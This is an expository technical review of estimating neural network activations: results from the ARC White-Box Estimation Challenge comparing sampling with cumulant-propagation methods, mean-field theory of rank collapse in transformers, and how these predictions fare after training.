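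Heraty's theory predicts an error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the full set, a third less than for random opposite pairs. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports an official error of 2.42 × 10⁻⁷ for an entry based on this set. The actual error of random sampling was 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the gain over it is larger than the theory predicts. A likely reason is that the finite-width variation in signal size arises mostly in the early layers and changes smoothly with direction, so a 5-design averages much of it out.

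Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, compared several sets on 50 networks at the same nominal cost:

| Directions | Squared error relative to Kerdock |
|---|---|
| Random Gaussian inputs | 2.36 |
| Sobol sequence with opposites | 1.39 |
| Randomly rotated simplex | 1.35 |
| Hadamard bases with random signs | 1.02 |
| 128 Kerdock bases | 1.00 |
| 128 Kerdock bases and the coordinate axes | 0.81 |

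The last row is in doubt because ely2sh measured a gain of only about 1% from adding the coordinate axes. The two tests used different networks and procedures, and nobody has reconciled their results.

The error falls faster with Kerdock bases than with random sampling, roughly as the number of bases to the power −1.2. In skye_nygaard's tests, using only 64 of the 129 bases raised the error 2.8-fold. The full set was therefore worth running, but it took 98.9% of the budget. Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, which needs seven block products instead of the usual eight, cut this to 64% without changing the error. This alone improved the score by a factor of 1.54.

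Depth also lets a program save computation in another way. According to the mean-field formula for pre-activations, about 60% of the neurons in the last layer of a 256 × 32 network have a mean more than three standard deviations from zero. Half of these are almost always off, so a program can skip them. The other half are almost always on, so they are nearly linear and averaging them takes little computation. The SOX team built its entry on this classification, and several other teams adopted it.

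### Combining samples with an analytic estimate

A control variate uses a quantity with a known average to correct a sampling error. Let Y be an activation in the last layer and X one in an earlier layer, with sample means Ȳ and X̄ from the same inputs. The corrected estimate is

Ȳ − β(X̄ − μ_X),

where μ_X is the true average of X. If the sample happens to make X too large and X and Y tend to rise together, Y is probably too large as well, and the formula lowers it. With the best choice of β, the variance falls by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between X and Y.

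The control X should come from deep in the network, where it correlates strongly with the output, but its mean μ_X is known exactly only in the first layer. An error b in μ_X shifts the result by βb, and sampling more inputs does not reduce this shift. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that first-layer controls made the estimate slightly worse, while a layer-6 control whose mean was approximated analytically reduced the error 2.4-fold. A control in the second-to-last layer would have reduced it 110-fold if its true mean had been known. Analytic estimates that are too inaccurate to win on their own can therefore still improve sampling.

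Team Puffi's best entry runs all 129 bases through the network and compares their average in layer 9 with an analytic estimate. The analytic method tracks means, covariances and parts of the third and fourth cumulants, and uses 90 coefficients fitted on other networks. At layer 9, its error was about half that of the factored method with K = 3. A linear map, fitted separately for each network, predicts how much of the layer 9 difference reaches the last layer. On 50 test networks, subtracting three quarters of the predicted amount lowered the error by 17.6%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 26%.

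The gain is smaller than 2.4-fold partly because a good set of directions already removes the error that simple controls would correct. In one test that jamesrahenry cites, a linear control reduced the error 1.42-fold with random inputs but only 1.04-fold with a Sobol sequence. Heraty proved that, after subtracting its average over the sphere, any control that is a polynomial of degree up to 5 in the input has no effect on the full Kerdock set.

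Team Puffi also submitted a mechanistic entry. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes it as an attempt to build on the algorithm of Wu and colleagues. The entry tracks third cumulants and rebuilds the fourth from at most four patterns in the covariances, with fitted coefficients. According to jamesrahenry, its error was 77% lower than that of the factored method with K = 3 and 48% lower than with K = 4, while using about 1/200 of the compute of K = 4. It was still about eight times less accurate than Kerdock directions on the same networks.

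| Phase 1 entry | Method | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| skye_nygaard | Kerdock directions | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Team Puffi | Kerdock directions with control variate | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Henry | Covariances, corrected with a small sample | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Team Puffi | Cumulants without sampling | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ |
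| Pepper | Learned propagation without sampling | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.95 × 10⁻⁶ |

Team Puffi's sampling-based entry scored 18 times better than its mechanistic one. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports that a sampler scored 23 times better than the same contestant's covariance method. Before the competition, the Alignment Research Center had strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

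### The reversal at width 1,024 and depth 16

AIcrowd acknowledged that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variants of sampling, and it made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation. This cut the depth-to-width ratio L/n by a factor of eight. Because the organisers chose a shape that favours mechanistic methods, Phase 2 is not an independent test of whether those methods beat sampling, but it does test Wu and colleagues' conjecture that the relative error scales as (L/n)ᴷ.

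| Method | Error at 256 × 32 | Error at 1,024 × 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, full budget | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Covariance propagation (K = 2) | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Factored third cumulants (K = 3) | about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Third cumulants and a fourth-cumulant term | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

The figures for 1,024 × 16 come from 504aldo, except that the value of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ follows from Team Puffi's comparison of its mechanistic entry with K = 3. From 256 × 32 to 1,024 × 16, the error relative to the variance over inputs fell about 30-fold for K = 2 and about 500-fold for K = 3, compared with the 64-fold and 512-fold drops that the conjecture predicts. The close match for K = 3 is partly luck, because contestants' figures for this method at 256 × 32 differ several-fold. Still, the change of shape clearly reduced the error far more when using third cumulants than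 when using covariances.

Even covariance propagation now has a clear advantage over sampling. It takes about as much compute as running 1,500 random inputs through the network, and its error is 13 times lower than that of sampling with that many inputs. Sampling with the full compute budget is more accurate, but covariance propagation scores three times better because it uses only 2.4% of the budget.

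The factored method with K = 3 is much more accurate, but its published form would use 3.7 times the budget. 504aldo's main achievement was to make it fit. Leaving out even one layer's contribution to the third cumulants raised the final error about fourfold. But to apply ReLU, the algorithm needs only the third cumulants of the pre-activations in which at least two of the three neurons are the same, which form an n × n table instead of an n × n × n one. Rearranging the calculation of this table, without any approximation, reduced the method's use to half the budget.

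A second saving in computation is possible because a layer's contribution in a deep random network concentrates in fewer directions as it passes through more weight matrices. Measured by sum of squares, 128 of the 1,024 directions hold 53% of the contribution after one layer and at least 92% after five. 504aldo therefore compresses older contributions to 384 shared directions, and still older ones to 224. Using far fewer directions sharply increased the error. Together with Strassen's method, this compression reduced the computation to a quarter of the budget and the score to 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, about 220 times better than plain sampling.

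Much of the progress on the leaderboard was of this kind. After three early versions, the error of 504aldo's entry barely changed, while the compute it used halved. Another contestant improved the published code's score by 3.5% by changing one constant, which controls how deeply Strassen's method is nested. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awards separate prizes for algorithmic ideas. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants, careful performance optimisation and opaque code from language models.

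The two competition shapes differ in both width and depth, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling at equal compute for five widths and seven depths. At width 64, sampling became more accurate than the analytic method before 24 layers. This crossover came at greater depths in wider networks, reaching 48 layers or more at width 1,024. At the Phase 1 shape, 256 × 32, the median ratio of the two errors was 1.04, so Phase 1 was almost exactly at the crossover. The crossover depth decreases with better sampling and increases with better analytic methods.

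### The disputed fourth-cumulant term

The last halving of 504aldo's error came from fourth cumulants, which were too expensive to track in full. The algorithm needs them mainly in the form of an n × n matrix G in each layer. 504aldo found that, off the diagonal, this matrix is nearly proportional to the covariance matrix C,

Gᵢⱼ ≈ λ Cᵢⱼ for i ≠ j,

with a single number λ for each layer. The covariances are already available, so the approximation costs almost nothing. It reduced the error from 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁸. 504aldo reported that the fit improved with depth, explaining between 66% and 97% of the variation in G.

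Another contestant tested this law in a different program and found the opposite trend. The law explained 99.8% of the variation in the first layer, but the fit worsened steadily, to 5% in layer 15. Shuffling the entries of the covariance matrix as a control reduced the fit to zero, so the small remaining fit was real. The contestant asked whether the two programs were measuring the same thing.

Both results can be right because the two contestants used different fourth cumulants. The second contestant used those of pairs of neurons, κ₄(hᵢ, hᵢ, hⱼ, hⱼ). These enter only the diagonal of 504aldo's matrix. The off-diagonal entries consist mainly of fourth cumulants that involve three different neurons, one of them twice.

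The exchange also exposed a mistake in 504aldo's description, and 504aldo corrected the documentation. The published fit was for the covariances after ReLU on two networks, while later versions of the program used those before ReLU. The law explained about half of the variation in the pre-ReLU covariances in the first layer of eight networks, at least 95% from about the fourth layer on, and nearly 99% in the deepest layers.

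The best evidence for the law is its effect on the final estimate. Using the full matrix instead of the approximation gives an error of 2.0 × 10⁻⁸, so the single number per layer captures about 90% of the improvement. The reason it works is unknown. The values of λ were fitted to eight public networks of the same shape, and other shapes would probably need new values.

### Entries without an explanation

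The leading entries in both phases were undocumented when these reports appeared. Two entries at the top of the Phase 1 leaderboard had scores of 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, far below anything a published method could explain, and disappeared when AIcrowd rescored the entries. The new leader's error was 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, about a fifth of the error of Kerdock directions, and its method was not public either.

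By Heraty's theorem, no fixed set of 66,048 directions with nonnegative weights can be expected to reach that level. jamesrahenry suggests that the leader may have adapted its directions or their weights to each network. The contestant andrei_bulzan tried unequal weights, averaging the outputs separately for each of the 129 bases and then combining the averages. Weights chosen using the true answer removed 96% of the squared error, but those he chose without it removed only about 1%.

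Better mechanistic methods may also be possible at 256 × 32. According to jamesrahenry, the contestant trim_qewas gave an analytic method the true means and covariances and each neuron's true third and fourth cumulants. Its score would have been 8.2 × 10⁻⁹, about eleven times better than Team Puffi's best entry. These statistics are enough to beat the published samplers, but nobody has shown how to compute them accurately enough within the budget.

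In Phase 2, the leading entry on 10 September had an error of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ and used 16% of the budget, both lower than for 504aldo's entry. 504aldo calculated that no compression of the representation in its own entry could bring budget use down to 16%, and guessed that the leader does not track third cumulants layer by layer.

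## Do the predictions hold for attention and transformers?

The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, combines multilayer perceptrons with self-attention. Its input is a sequence of T tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, each represented by a list of n numbers. Mean-field theory predicts signal sizes, token similarities and gradients in random transformers quite closely, but these predictions are again ensemble averages.

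### How attention changes the theory

A transformer alternates between attention layers and small MLPs, both with skip connections. The MLP processes each token separately, so tokens exchange information only through attention. For tokens X₁, …, X_T, an attention layer first computes a score for every pair,

sᵢⱼ = (QXᵢ)·(KXⱼ)/√n,

where Q and K are weight matrices, called the query and key matrices. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive mixing weights that add up to 1 for each token i:

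Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ)/Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

The output for token i is V Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Xⱼ, where V is a third weight matrix. The sum is a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights Aᵢⱼ depend on the tokens themselves.

In an MLP, one can calculate the size of a signal without knowing how similar it is to other signals, but in an attention layer one has to calculate size and similarity together. This is because attention averages tokens, and the average of T unrelated tokens has 1/T of the mean square of a single token, while the average of T identical tokens has the same mean square as each token. Let q be the mean square of a token's coordinates, let p be the average product of the coordinates of two different tokens in the same sequence, and let c = p/q be their similarity. Most studies assume that every pair of tokens has the same p, so q and p describe the whole sequence.

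### Why tokens become alike

Under ordinary initialisation the scores have a variance of about 1, so the mixing weights are uneven but spread over many tokens. The simplest approximation sets every weight to 1/T. Every token then receives the same average, so without skip connections all tokens are identical after one layer. Researchers call this rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank 1.

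Real attention is not exactly uniform, so some differences between tokens survive each layer. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) showed how quickly they disappear. Let R be the matrix of differences between the tokens and a common vector. Adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change its softmax, so only the part of the scores that is quadratic in R can make two tokens attend differently. The resulting attention weights multiply R again, so the differences in the next layer are proportional to the cube of the old ones. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a difference of 0.5 shrinks to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three.

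This bound holds for every set of weights below a certain size, not just on average over random weights. But it is only an upper limit on the differences, and it guarantees collapse only if both the weights and the initial differences are small. In experiments, Dong and colleagues saw collapse well outside that range.

Random-matrix theory describes the same effect in a single attention layer. The rows of A add up to 1, so any component shared by all tokens passes through unchanged. A rough calculation for T tokens and scores of variance σ_A² gives the other singular values of A a root mean square of √((exp(σ_A²) − 1)/T). This is about 0.04 for 1,024 tokens and a score variance of 1, so an attention layer shrinks most differences between tokens about 25-fold. *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* (2025) derives the full distribution of these smaller singular values when T and n grow in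 proportion, and proves that it is the same as in a simpler linear model. The result covers one random matrix, not a product of many layers or trained weights.

### What skip connections preserve

With skip connections, the output of a network of pure attention layers is a sum over paths, each of which passes through some layers and skips the others. An attention layer usually contains several parallel copies of the attention mechanism, called heads. With L layers of H heads, the number of paths through exactly l layers is the binomial coefficient of L and l times Hˡ. The contributions of long paths collapse, but short paths preserve differences between tokens, and the path that skips every layer returns the input unchanged. Dong and colleagues conclude that skip connections do the most to prevent collapse, but their formal result shows only that some choices of weights avoid it, such as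 V = 0 in every layer.

Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, calculated what happens with random weights. They assume uniform attention, which they prove in the limit of very large query and key vectors, and report that simulations with vectors of about 512 numbers agree closely with the theory. For a long sequence and an attention branch multiplied by α, their result amounts to

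new q = q + α²p, new p = p + α²p.

The difference q − p stays constant, while p grows by a factor of 1 + α² in every layer. The tokens therefore keep their differences, but these become smaller relative to the growing component they share. If α does not depend on depth, the similarity c approaches 1.

The name "rank collapse" is slightly misleading for networks with skip connections. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) points out that adding a matrix with continuously distributed random entries to a rank-deficient one raises its rank with probability 1. The exact rank therefore generally does not fall, and "growing similarity" is a better description.

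Multiplying the branches by 1/√L prevents the collapse. With α² = a/L, the similarity in a very deep network approaches

c₀eᵃ/(1 − c₀ + c₀eᵃ),

where c₀ is the similarity of the input tokens. For a = 1 and c₀ = 0.1, the limit is 0.23. Noci and colleagues derive this for MLP blocks with a linear activation function, which multiply p and q by the same factor and so leave c unchanged. A ReLU block brings tokens closer together, as the correlation map predicts, while a tanh block with large weights drives them apart. The bound of Dong and colleagues also allows slower collapse when the MLPs can enlarge differences, at the price of making the network more sensitive to small changes in its input.

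Rank collapse also makes the gradients for Q and K vanish. If all tokens are identical, changing the mixing weights does not change the average of the tokens, so these gradients are exactly zero. The gradient for V depends on the average token and does not vanish. Even without collapse, the gradients for Q and K grow as the cube of the token size, while the gradient for V grows linearly. Noci and colleagues suggest that these unequal gradients explain why transformers are usually trained with methods such as Adam, which adapt the step size for each weight.

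They also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to translate German into English. Without branch scaling, tokens were more alike at initialisation in deeper networks, and it was harder to undo this collapse by training. *Homogenized Transformers* (2026) also treats avoiding collapse at initialisation as necessary for deep attention networks to learn useful features.

A collapse may be hard to reverse by changing the training objective. *Force without transmission* (2026) weakened the skip connections of small transformers until the tokens collapsed, then continued training copies with extra loss terms that rewarded higher-rank representations. None of these losses reversed the collapse. This fits the vanishing query and key gradients that Noci and colleagues calculated.

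### Where the normalisation goes

The original transformer uses post-norm, which applies layer normalisation after adding each branch to the skip connection. Many later transformers use pre-norm, which normalises only the input to each branch. The recursion above, with a small change for pre-norm, shows how the two differ. The table assumes attention layers without MLPs, uniform attention, a long sequence and an initial similarity of 0.1. The calculation is informal and does not come from a published source.

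| Attention layers | Post-norm, or no normalisation | Pre-norm | No normalisation, branches scaled by 1/√L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.9999 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 64 | 1.0000 | 0.98 | 0.23 |

With post-norm, the branch and the skip connection have comparable sizes in every layer, so 1 − c eventually halves with each layer. With pre-norm, the signal on the skip connection grows while each branch adds a limited amount, so later layers have less effect and 1 − c falls only as 1/l.

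*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) includes the MLP blocks and also calculates the gradients. Suppose each MLP adds m to the mean square q of a token, and attention adds a when all tokens are alike. In a pre-norm transformer, q then grows in proportion to the number of blocks b, where a block is one attention layer and one MLP. Each MLP multiplies the mean square of the gradient by 1 + m/q, and the product of these factors grows as b^(m/(m + a)). For m = 1/2 and a = 1 the exponent is 1/3, so a network with 16 times as many blocks has a mean squared gradient only about 2.5 times as large.

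Some recent transformers replace layer normalisation with a function similar to tanh, applied to each coordinate separately. The mean squared gradient then grows as the exponential of √b, as in residual tanh networks without attention, but the tokens stay further apart. Alekseev's equation gives a limiting similarity of 1 for pre-norm with a ReLU MLP, and about 0.90 for the tanh-like functions with the same m and a.

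Alekseev tested the gradient predictions on a vision transformer with 128 blocks, using 120 images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In the middle and deep blocks, predictions were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measurements. They were less accurate in the early blocks, where some pairs of image patches are more similar than others, and when the attention weights were large. In training experiments, the transformers with tanh-like functions were more sensitive to depth and initialisation than pre-norm transformers. Scaling down the inputs to these functions lowered the predicted gradient growth and made training stable over a wider range of settings. The theory therefore predicted which designs need careful tuning, but not their final loss.

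There seems to be no theory for transformers with a third arrangement, which normalises both before and after each branch. The closest evidence comes from *Transforming Rank*, which measures residual ReLU networks at initialisation. Normalising a branch's input did not prevent these networks from collapsing, although layer normalisation slowed the collapse by subtracting the mean. Normalising the branch's output prevented collapse only if it subtracted the mean. Subtracting the mean may not work for attention, where the problem is that every token receives the same average vector, because removing the mean of that vector's coordinates leaves most of the vector in place.

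### Predicting which transformers train

Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, dropped the assumption of uniform attention and tested whether the theory predicts the loss after training. For normalised tokens with similarity c, their formulas for the output of an attention layer are

mean square = [1 + (T − 1) c u]/[1 + (T − 1) u], with u = exp(−σ_A²(1 − c)),

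average product of two tokens = [1 + (T − 1) c w]/[1 + (T − 1) w], with w = exp(−σ_A² c(1 − c)).

The mean square of an attention output and the average product of two outputs are both weighted averages of 1 and c, because each output is a weighted sum of tokens, and a token's overlap is 1 with itself and c with any other token. With 256 unrelated tokens (c = 0) and a score variance σ_A² of 1, the mean square is 0.0105 and the average product is 0.0039, so the outputs have a similarity of 0.37 after one layer. As σ_A² approaches zero, the mean square and average product converge, and the outputs become almost identical.

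The derivation replaces the average of the softmax ratio with a ratio of averages, which is reasonable if no single token dominates. Adding the skip connection and the mean-field formulas for a two-layer tanh MLP gives a complete recursion for q and p. Cowsik and colleagues compared its predictions with simulations of 16-layer transformers with 256 tokens of 64 numbers each. The predictions closely matched the measured sizes and similarities, with a small bias in the deeper layers. With branches multiplied by 1/√8, tokens collapsed when the standard deviation σw of the rescaled MLP weights was below about 2. Above that, they settled at a similarity below 1.

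Two exponents describe behaviour near collapse. The angle exponent is the logarithm of the factor by which each block multiplies 1 − c, and the gradient exponent is the corresponding growth rate for the squared Jacobian. In an MLP both equal log χ, so they are zero at the same weight scale. In a transformer they differ, because attention averages away differences between tokens but passes on a change that all tokens share. Gradients can therefore explode while the tokens are still collapsing. When the angle exponent is zero, 1 − c shrinks only as 1/L, as it does in a critical tanh network.

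To test the predictions on training, Cowsik and colleagues trained 16-layer transformers on Food-101, which contains photographs of 101 kinds of food, for 15 passes through the data. They varied the branch strength α and σw. The test loss was lowest where both exponents were close to zero, and having only one at zero was not enough to reach that loss. As either exponent moved away from zero, the loss rose, up to the level of random guessing.

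The two exponents "predict" the final loss only in a limited sense, because Cowsik and colleagues fitted the weights in their loss formula to the same training runs. They used one dataset and one depth, and they describe the fit as excellent without giving an error in the main text. They also multiplied the skip connections by √(1 − α²), which is not standard. This keeps the tokens' size bounded but weakens the main protection against collapse. The result is good evidence that initial signal statistics determine whether such a transformer can be trained, but not that they would predict the loss of a new architecture on new data.

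Language models usually have a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Tokens at different positions then average over different numbers of tokens, so the assumption that all pairs of tokens are equally similar fails. Cowsik and colleagues had no formula for this case and measured the two exponents numerically. Both were higher than without the mask but depended on α and σw in much the same way.

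A theory of signal sizes can also be useful without predicting the loss. In *Transformers Get Stable*, Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024) derive formulas for the sizes of signals and gradients in a complete transformer and use them to choose the scale of its weights and branches. They trained models with 1,000 layers using the resulting scheme. The formulas also cover dropout, correlation between tokens and the initial query and key weights, which earlier theories had neglected.

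### When attention is too concentrated

Larger query and key weights counteract rank collapse by making attention less uniform, but they can also make it too concentrated. The mixing weights of one token form a probability distribution, whose entropy is log T if attention is uniform and zero if a single token receives all of it. Giorlandino and Goldt (2026), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, study both extremes in one theory. They call the concentrated extreme entropy collapse and associate it with unstable training.

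Giorlandino and Goldt's theory treats the scores like the energy levels in the Random Energy Model, a model from statistical physics in which every state has an independent random energy. When the query and key weights have low variance, the theory reproduces rank collapse and gives the minimum skip-connection strength that preserves differences between tokens. When the variance is high, the signal persists but attention concentrates on a few tokens. They use these calculations to derive diagrams that show which combinations of initial settings should allow training.

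The analogy also shows where the formulas of Cowsik and colleagues stop being accurate. For unrelated tokens, they predict that attention concentrates once the score variance exceeds about log T, or 5.5 for 256 tokens. In the Random Energy Model, this change occurs at 2 log T, or about 11. Between these values, a ratio of averages is misleading because rare, very large scores dominate the average of an exponential, and a typical row of 256 scores contains none of them. Standard initialisation gives a score variance near 1, far below both thresholds.

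Entropy collapse may be easier to reverse than rank collapse. *Force without transmission* cites a 2026 study by Hofmann and Mäder in which adding a loss term restored attention in networks that had already collapsed.

### Why there is no equivalent of cumulant propagation yet

For an MLP, the correlation map gives the spread of the neurons' average activations. The mean-field results above do not give even this for transformers, because the token similarity c compares tokens within one sequence, not independent inputs. Under uniform attention, the average product of two tokens from different sequences grows by the same factor as p, so it remains zero if it starts at zero. The tokens in each sequence then become identical while different sequences stay unrelated, so this collapse gives no information about a neuron's average activation over many sequences.

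As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a method for estimating the average activations of attention layers with fixed weights, although researchers have estimated the probabilities of rare outputs in small trained transformers. Wu and colleagues' algorithm covers only networks whose activation functions act on each coordinate separately.

One special case has an exact answer. Suppose that the tokens are independent Gaussians with mean zero and covariance Σ, and write the score of tokens x and X as xᵀMX, where the matrix M combines the query and key weights. In the limit of an infinitely long sequence, the weighted average that token x receives is

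E[X exp(xᵀMX)]/E[exp(xᵀMX)] = ΣMᵀx,

a formula that *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) uses in its proofs. The exponential weights shift the mean of the Gaussian and leave its covariance unchanged. Attention is then simply a linear function of x, as *Attention-based PCA* (2026) also shows for a simplified attention head. Like the formula for the first layer of an MLP, this applies to one given set of weights.

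For random weights, the limit is accurate only when the sequence is much longer than n. If T equals n and the scores have variance 1, a rough calculation gives a squared length of about 1 for the limiting average and about 2.7 for the random deviation from it. The output of an MLP after the attention layer would also depend on this deviation, so an estimator would have to include its covariance. The MLP would also make the tokens non-Gaussian before the next attention layer.

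For such tokens, attention lacks the exact linear step that cumulant propagation relies on, because the mixing weights depend on the same tokens that they multiply. Even if one replaces softmax with its linear approximation for small scores, the output contains products of three token coordinates, so its mean depends on third cumulants of the tokens and its covariance on cumulants up to the sixth. The full softmax also divides by a sum over all tokens, which is correlated with the numerator, and the average of such a ratio generally has no closed form.

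The amount of data to track is also much larger. A sequence of 256 tokens with 256 coordinates each has 65,536 values, and their covariance matrix has 4.3 billion entries. If all tokens are statistically interchangeable, two 256 × 256 matrices are enough, one for the covariances within a token and one for those between two tokens. These matrices would be the fixed-weight counterparts of q and p. But this simplification would not work for a language model, because causal masks and real text both make a token's statistics depend on its position.

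## Do the predictions survive training?

Gradient descent computes the change in each weight from activations and gradients throughout the network, so trained weights depend on one another and on the training data. Even if two weight matrices each look random on their own, applying one after the other can give very different results from applying two independent matrices. For example, suppose an n × n matrix W has independent Gaussian weights with variance 2/n. If W is multiplied by an independent matrix of the same kind, each diagonal entry of the product is a sum of n terms with random signs, so its typical size is 2/√n, or 0.125 at width 256. If W is multiplied by its own transpose, which has the same distribution as the independent matrix, every term is a square and the sum is close to 2.

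Mean-field theory averages over fresh weights in every layer, and the guarantee for cumulant propagation assumes that each weight matrix is independent of the errors from earlier layers. Neither assumption holds after training. A few exact results still hold. For example, a first-layer neuron's average activation is 0.399 times the norm of its row of weights, whatever those weights are, as long as the inputs are standard Gaussian. Sampling is also as reliable as it was before training.

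### Networks whose weights barely move

A very wide network can learn while its weights hardly change. Suppose a network of width n has a single output y, a sum of the last activations with weights of typical size 1/√n. The derivative of y with respect to a hidden weight Wᵢⱼ is δᵢhⱼ, where the activation hⱼ is of order 1 and the gradient δᵢ is of order 1/√n. A layer has n² of these derivatives, and their squares add up to about n. The smallest weight change that moves y by 1 therefore has length about 1/√n. It changes each weight by about 1/n of its size, or 0.4% at width 256, and moves each pre-activation by about 1/√n, or 0.06. These n shifts all push the output in the same direction, so together they move it by 1.

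Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, turned this observation into a theory of training. They define a kernel, a measure of similarity between two inputs, as the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to all the weights:

K(x, x′) = ∇y(x) · ∇y(x′).

For gradient descent with small steps on the squared error, the output for any input x changes as

dy(x)/dt = −η Σₐ K(x, xₐ)(y(xₐ) − tₐ),

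where xₐ and tₐ are the training inputs and targets and η is the learning rate. In the infinite-width limit that they study, K keeps its initial value throughout training, so the equation is linear and has an exact solution. Researchers call this the lazy regime.

For ReLU networks with He initialisation, the correlation map f determines the kernel. Up to an overall constant, and for signals of equal size,

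K⁽ˡ⁾ = f′(c⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) K⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + c⁽ˡ⁾, starting from K⁽⁰⁾ = c⁽⁰⁾.

After four layers, the kernel is 5 for an input with itself and 1.43 for two unrelated inputs. As depth grows, the kernel for any two different inputs, however similar, approaches 1/4 of its value for an input with itself. The trained network then gives nearly the same output for every new input. So the loss of information that mean-field theory predicts at initialisation also limits what a lazy network can learn.

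Whole-layer averages keep their initial values in this regime, but estimates for individual neurons become inaccurate. A shift of 0.06 in a pre-activation can change the neuron's average activation by several hundredths, whereas sampling 65,000 random inputs estimates that average to within about 0.002. An estimator would have to recompute its estimates from the trained weights.

The lazy regime also leaves out much of what makes neural networks useful, because with a fixed kernel the hidden layers do not learn new features from the data. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, computed the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network exactly. On CIFAR-10, the kernel was about 6 percentage points less accurate than the corresponding finite network without batch normalisation.

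### Networks that learn features

Whether a wide network is lazy depends on how its weights and learning rates scale with width. If the output weights start at size 1/n instead of 1/√n, the gradients δᵢ are also smaller, and the output can move by 1 only if the pre-activations move by an amount of order 1. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2021) studies which scalings have a sensible infinite-width limit. In one of these, the maximal update parametrisation, every layer's activations change as much as they can without diverging as the width increases.

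The averaged quantities still obey equations in this limit, but the equations now have to follow training as well as depth. Dynamical mean-field theory, which Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) developed for deep networks in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, describes a typical neuron. Its pre-activation for input x at training time t has the form

z(x, t) = ζ(x, t) + γ ∫₀ᵗ Σₐ eₐ(s) gₐ(s) Φ(x, xₐ; t, s) ds.

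The first term comes from the initial weights and the second from all the updates since. In the second term, eₐ is the remaining error on training input a, and gₐ is the neuron's rescaled gradient. Φ is the product of the activations for x at time t and for xₐ at time s, averaged over the previous layer. The constant γ sets the strength of feature learning, and γ = 0 gives the lazy regime. The first term is no longer simply Gaussian, because gradients have passed back through the same initial weights.

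Φ is itself an average over neurons that obey an equation of this kind, so Φ and the neurons' equations have to be solved together. A common method is to guess Φ, simulate many typical neurons, recompute Φ from them and repeat. The solution predicts how the loss and the similarities between inputs develop during training, but finding it takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 training inputs and 1,000 time steps, Φ has 10¹² entries for each layer.

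The most useful practical result depends only on the scaling with width. Under the maximal update parametrisation, the best learning rate stays roughly the same as the network gets wider. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) used this to tune a language model with 40 million parameters and transfer its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and tuning took 7% as much compute as training it.

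These theories still give ensemble averages. Gradient descent treats all the neurons in a layer alike, so the predicted average is the same for each neuron throughout training, as it is at initialisation. Mikewins, an ARC researcher who worked on the algorithm for random MLPs, says the difference between averaging over weights and averaging over inputs is so easy to miss that every talk on the subject includes a slide about it. Mikewins mentions wide MLPs trained in the maximal-update regime as one intermediate test case for extending the algorithm.

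### What the spectrum of trained weights shows

Feature learning can visibly change the singular values of a weight matrix. A gradient step on one training input adds the product of a column vector and a row vector to the matrix, and this product has only one nonzero singular value, θ. To move all the pre-activations by an amount of order 1, each weight needs to change by only about 1/√n of its size, but θ is then of order 1. Under He initialisation, the singular values of the initial matrix range from 0 to 2√2 (about 2.83), so a small change to every weight can add a component whose singular value is comparable to the largest of them.

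If the learned component is unrelated to the random part, random-matrix theory predicts an outlying singular value at

θ + 2/θ, provided that θ is above √2.

With θ = 3, the outlier is at 3.67, well outside the random bulk. With θ = 1.2, there is no outlier, and the singular values look the same as before training. A bulk that matches random-matrix theory may therefore still contain learned structure.

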